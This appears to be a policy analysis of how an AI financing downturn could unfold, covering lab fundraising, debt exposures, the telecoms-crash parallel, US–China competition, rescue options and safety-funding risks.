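The first sign of a downturn would be AI laboratories raising less than they planned. According to Nairametrics (2026), OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, to $15–20 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* adds that OpenAI has delayed its share listing and is working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors. The new valuation was 47% above the previous one, but OpenAI was seeking far less than the $122 billion it raised in March.

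OpenAI's planned spending is much larger than either round. In November 2025 Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year if spread evenly. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. A $20 billion round would cover six weeks of the first plan or two months of the second. OpenAI has to pay for the rest out of revenue or build less.

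In a downturn, a laboratory may have to stop expanding long before it has to close. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs in the third quarter, so without new investors it could probably keep serving customers but could not pay for all the computing it has promised to buy. Laboratories with less revenue would have to merge, find a wealthy parent company or shut down.

Cloud companies and data-centre owners would then lose tenants, and many have borrowed against those tenants' promised rent. Chipmakers would lose sales and money they had invested in their own customers. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such circular deals since 2023. Investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and were promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return.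 If a laboratory breaks its promise, the investor's sales forecast and the value of its stake both fall.

When investors have borrowed, prices can fall faster. Realtid's *IMF* recounts that in July 2026 lenders demanded more collateral from Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fund had to sell some of its AI holdings. A year earlier, the IMF's chief economist thought a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system, because companies were mostly financing the boom with shares rather than loans.

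In a downturn, banks, chipmakers and pension savers would turn to their governments, including some in countries with no frontier laboratory. South Korea's main share index fell 6% on 25 November, more than the Nasdaq 100 had fallen at the time of The Irish Times report, because two memory-chip makers account for about half of the Korean index. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave governments much less room to help than in past shocks. American consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, so the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could not easily cut interest rates to soften a crash.

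### The sums at risk

The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) published new counts in November. The Fed's figures appear in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) and Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). The ECB's appear in Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) and Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

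| Exposure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by large US technology companies up to 2030 | $5.5 trillion (forecast) | ECB, cited by Realtid |
| Computing-related debt issued in 2026, to October | $680 billion, five times the 2023 total | Fed, cited by Schroeder |
| Debt on the books of the seven largest AI companies, end of 2026 | More than $800 billion (forecast) | Fed governor, cited by Mint |
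| Guarantees, contracts and future leases of seven technology companies | About $3 trillion | Fed, cited by Mint |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies, including Anthropic | More than $4 trillion | ECB, cited by Lichtenberg |
| Largest US banks' exposure to technology, data centres and utilities | Nearly $1 trillion | Fed, cited by Mint |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The off-balance-sheet commitments are the hardest to judge. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl held 80%, an arrangement that keeps the full debt off Meta's accounts. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, such debts will gradually appear on technology companies' balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings. The Fed sees one benefit in these links, because rich companies may absorb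 losses that would otherwise fall on weaker ones.

### What survived the telecoms crash

The Fed compares the AI boom with the building of telecoms networks in the late 1990s. American companies borrowed heavily and laid fibre-optic cable faster than internet traffic grew, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products. When investors stopped funding the networks, customers defaulted. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

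The cables survived, though most carried no traffic in 2002. New owners, some of them foreign, bought them cheaply and later used them for video and cloud services. Singapore's state-owned ST Telemedia and Hong Kong's Hutchison agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, whose network had cost billions. Hutchison withdrew after American security officials objected, and ST Telemedia bought the whole stake. A group led by the Chinese state company China Netcom took over the network of Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary.

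An AI crash would leave less behind, because chips age faster than fibre. If a cable lasts 25 years and a chip five, and each loses value evenly, two idle years would cost the cable 8% of its original value and the chip 40%. The ECB has warned that AI debts run longer than the useful life of many of the chips they pay for, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Buildings, power plants and grid connections last much longer, so a buyer after a crash might get a good site that needed new chips. Researchers would also keep their skills, but could take them to another company or country.

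The comparison also fails in two reassuring ways. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large profitable businesses outside AI, whereas WorldCom had no comparable businesses to rely on, and AI laboratories use new chips immediately. Both protections have limits. At most of the large cloud companies, investment exceeded operating cash flow this year, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

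### A fall confined to American markets

If American laboratories stopped adding compute while Chinese ones continued, existing chips would keep running, so the American lead would shrink only as fast as Chinese compute grew. ChinaTalk estimates that each doubling of relative compute is worth 3.25 months. If Chinese laboratories doubled their compute every year, the lead would fall from 6.5 months to between 3.25 and 4.9 months after one year, and to between zero and 3.25 months after two.

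The failure of one American laboratory would not necessarily shorten the lead. If one of five equal laboratories closed and the other four took its chips, each would have 25% more compute, worth about a month by the same formula. Google would probably survive, since it can pay for research from advertising.

Chinese laboratories would keep their funding. DeepSeek was near a $12 billion round in October, Nairametrics reports, and Beijing would have little need to add support. They would also win customers if American laboratories had to raise prices to cover their costs. But they would have fewer new American models to learn from, which would slow them as they approached the frontier.

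American AI laboratories would probably spend less on safety in a downturn. They rarely publish what they spend on it, so any forecast is a guess based on their incentives. A company short of money might cut expensive safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) expect businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do. If they are right, a laboratory that depends on business contracts would keep paying for reliability and data security, while one that depends on consumers would have less reason to. Neither kind of customer pays much for research on models escaping control.

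### A fall in both countries

A fall in one country alone is less likely than a fall in both, given how fast the November losses spread across Asia. If compute stopped growing in both countries, America would keep its present advantage, but the lag measured in months could still grow. If the pace of progress halved everywhere, a Chinese laboratory that now needs six months to match an American model would need twelve, even though the gap in ability had not changed.

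China's start-ups would suffer first. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on Hong Kong's stock market, while Alibaba and Tencent can fund their models with revenue from their other businesses. Beijing could use its chip and AI funds to replace some private money, and its stated priorities suggest it would favour chip factories and industrial uses over a costly attempt at AGI. It might also let some firms fail, as it let Tsinghua Unigroup default in 2020. Chinese laboratories would still copy American models, but both countries would produce fewer new ones.

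Slower progress would give safety researchers more time, and idle chips would be cheaper for universities to rent. But the researchers might also lose funding, because much of it comes from donors whose wealth is in technology. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed more than $130 million by mid-2022, some of it to AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it might not honour many of its grants.

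### A fall followed by an American rescue

A rescue would protect the American lead only if it kept researchers at work and compute in use. Repaying a data-centre owner's lenders might prevent a banking crisis without supporting any model training. On the figures above, funding OpenAI's planned compute would take $120–175 billion a year, roughly 2% of federal spending, and the other laboratories would ask for the same.

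Beijing might respond with more support for its own firms, though they couldn't quickly use the money to get more advanced chips. The American rescue would help Chinese laboratories in one way, because they would still have new American models to copy.

The government has the most influence over a laboratory's safety practices before it pays for a rescue. In 2009 the US government made General Motors replace its chief executive before lending the company more money, and it could likewise require a laboratory to accept outside testing. After paying, it would share the laboratory's interest in avoiding costly delays. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a government's power to protect national security may erode if one AI provider becomes too big to fail. A rescue in which one laboratory absorbs two others would make that more likely. Gertz and Kilcrease also say that when there are many suppliers,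 governments find it harder to control access to powerful AI and firms find it harder to agree on safety practices.

### Whether a crash would hand China the lead

People who fear that a downturn would favor China can point out that American laboratories depend on enormous amounts of private money, while their Chinese rivals are held back mainly by a shortage of chips, so a financial crash would hurt America more. Telecoms equipment is a discouraging precedent. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Huawei became the largest company in the industry. But Huawei also had a growing home market, low prices and cheap state credit, and its rise took about a decade.

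Others argue that a crash would slow both countries, because Chinese laboratories rent foreign chips and learn from American models. That seems right for the first year. China's shortage of chips would also limit how fast it could catch up during an American pause. On the assumptions above, America would lose its lead only after two to four years without progress, depending on how much Chinese laboratories still gained from following it. A short crash would hurt American investors far more than the American state, but a long one, in which Chinese chip production kept growing, could put China ahead.

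### Signs to watch

The availability of credit is a better guide than share prices, because a company can keep building while its shares fall but not if nobody will lend to it. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant and companies have shelved some bond sales. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) covers the threat to construction after the Democrats' election victory.

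| Sign | Latest reading | What would be more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' fundraising | OpenAI cut its target by a third to a half | A new round below the previous valuation |
| Cost of insuring debt | A record for the cloud company CoreWeave on 5 November | A similar rise for Microsoft or Amazon |
| Refinancing | Moody's warns about weaker borrowers' loans due in 2027–29 | A large data-centre owner defaults |
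| Construction | UBS puts about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk from pauses | Developers cancel orders for chips and power equipment |
| Chinese funding | DeepSeek close to $12 billion in October | State funds replace private investors |
| Safety work | Few published budgets | Laboratories dismiss safety staff or shut out evaluators |

### Decisions to take beforehand

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting leverage in AI finance, partly through rules on how much capital banks must hold against AI loans and how concentrated those loans may be. Regulators could also make companies publish their guarantees and future leases in one place. Both steps are easier before a crash, since forcing banks to cut lending during a crash would make it worse.

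A government can also list what it would save. The list might include military computing, the security of model parameters, and the electricity supply, but not any particular laboratory or its shareholders. Publishing it would discourage lenders from assuming a rescue, but only if they believed the government would stick to it. Agencies could also write contracts that let them keep running an installed model if its supplier fails.

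Bankruptcy courts generally try to get creditors the best price, so officials need rules on who may buy a failed laboratory's models and chips. American approval of the Global Crossing sale took more than a year. A frontier model would be out of date after that long, and someone would have to pay the staff who protect it from theft during the wait. A short list of approved buyers and a small fund for security would solve much of the problem. Gertz and Kilcrease also want antitrust officials to define acceptable levels of concentration, so they would know in advance which emergency mergers to refuse.

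Safety work needs funding that doesn't fall when AI share prices do. Legislators could fund independent evaluators from the ordinary budget and require the most important tests by law. A laboratory at risk of going out of business can quickly drop a voluntary commitment, but it would need the legislature to repeal a legal requirement.
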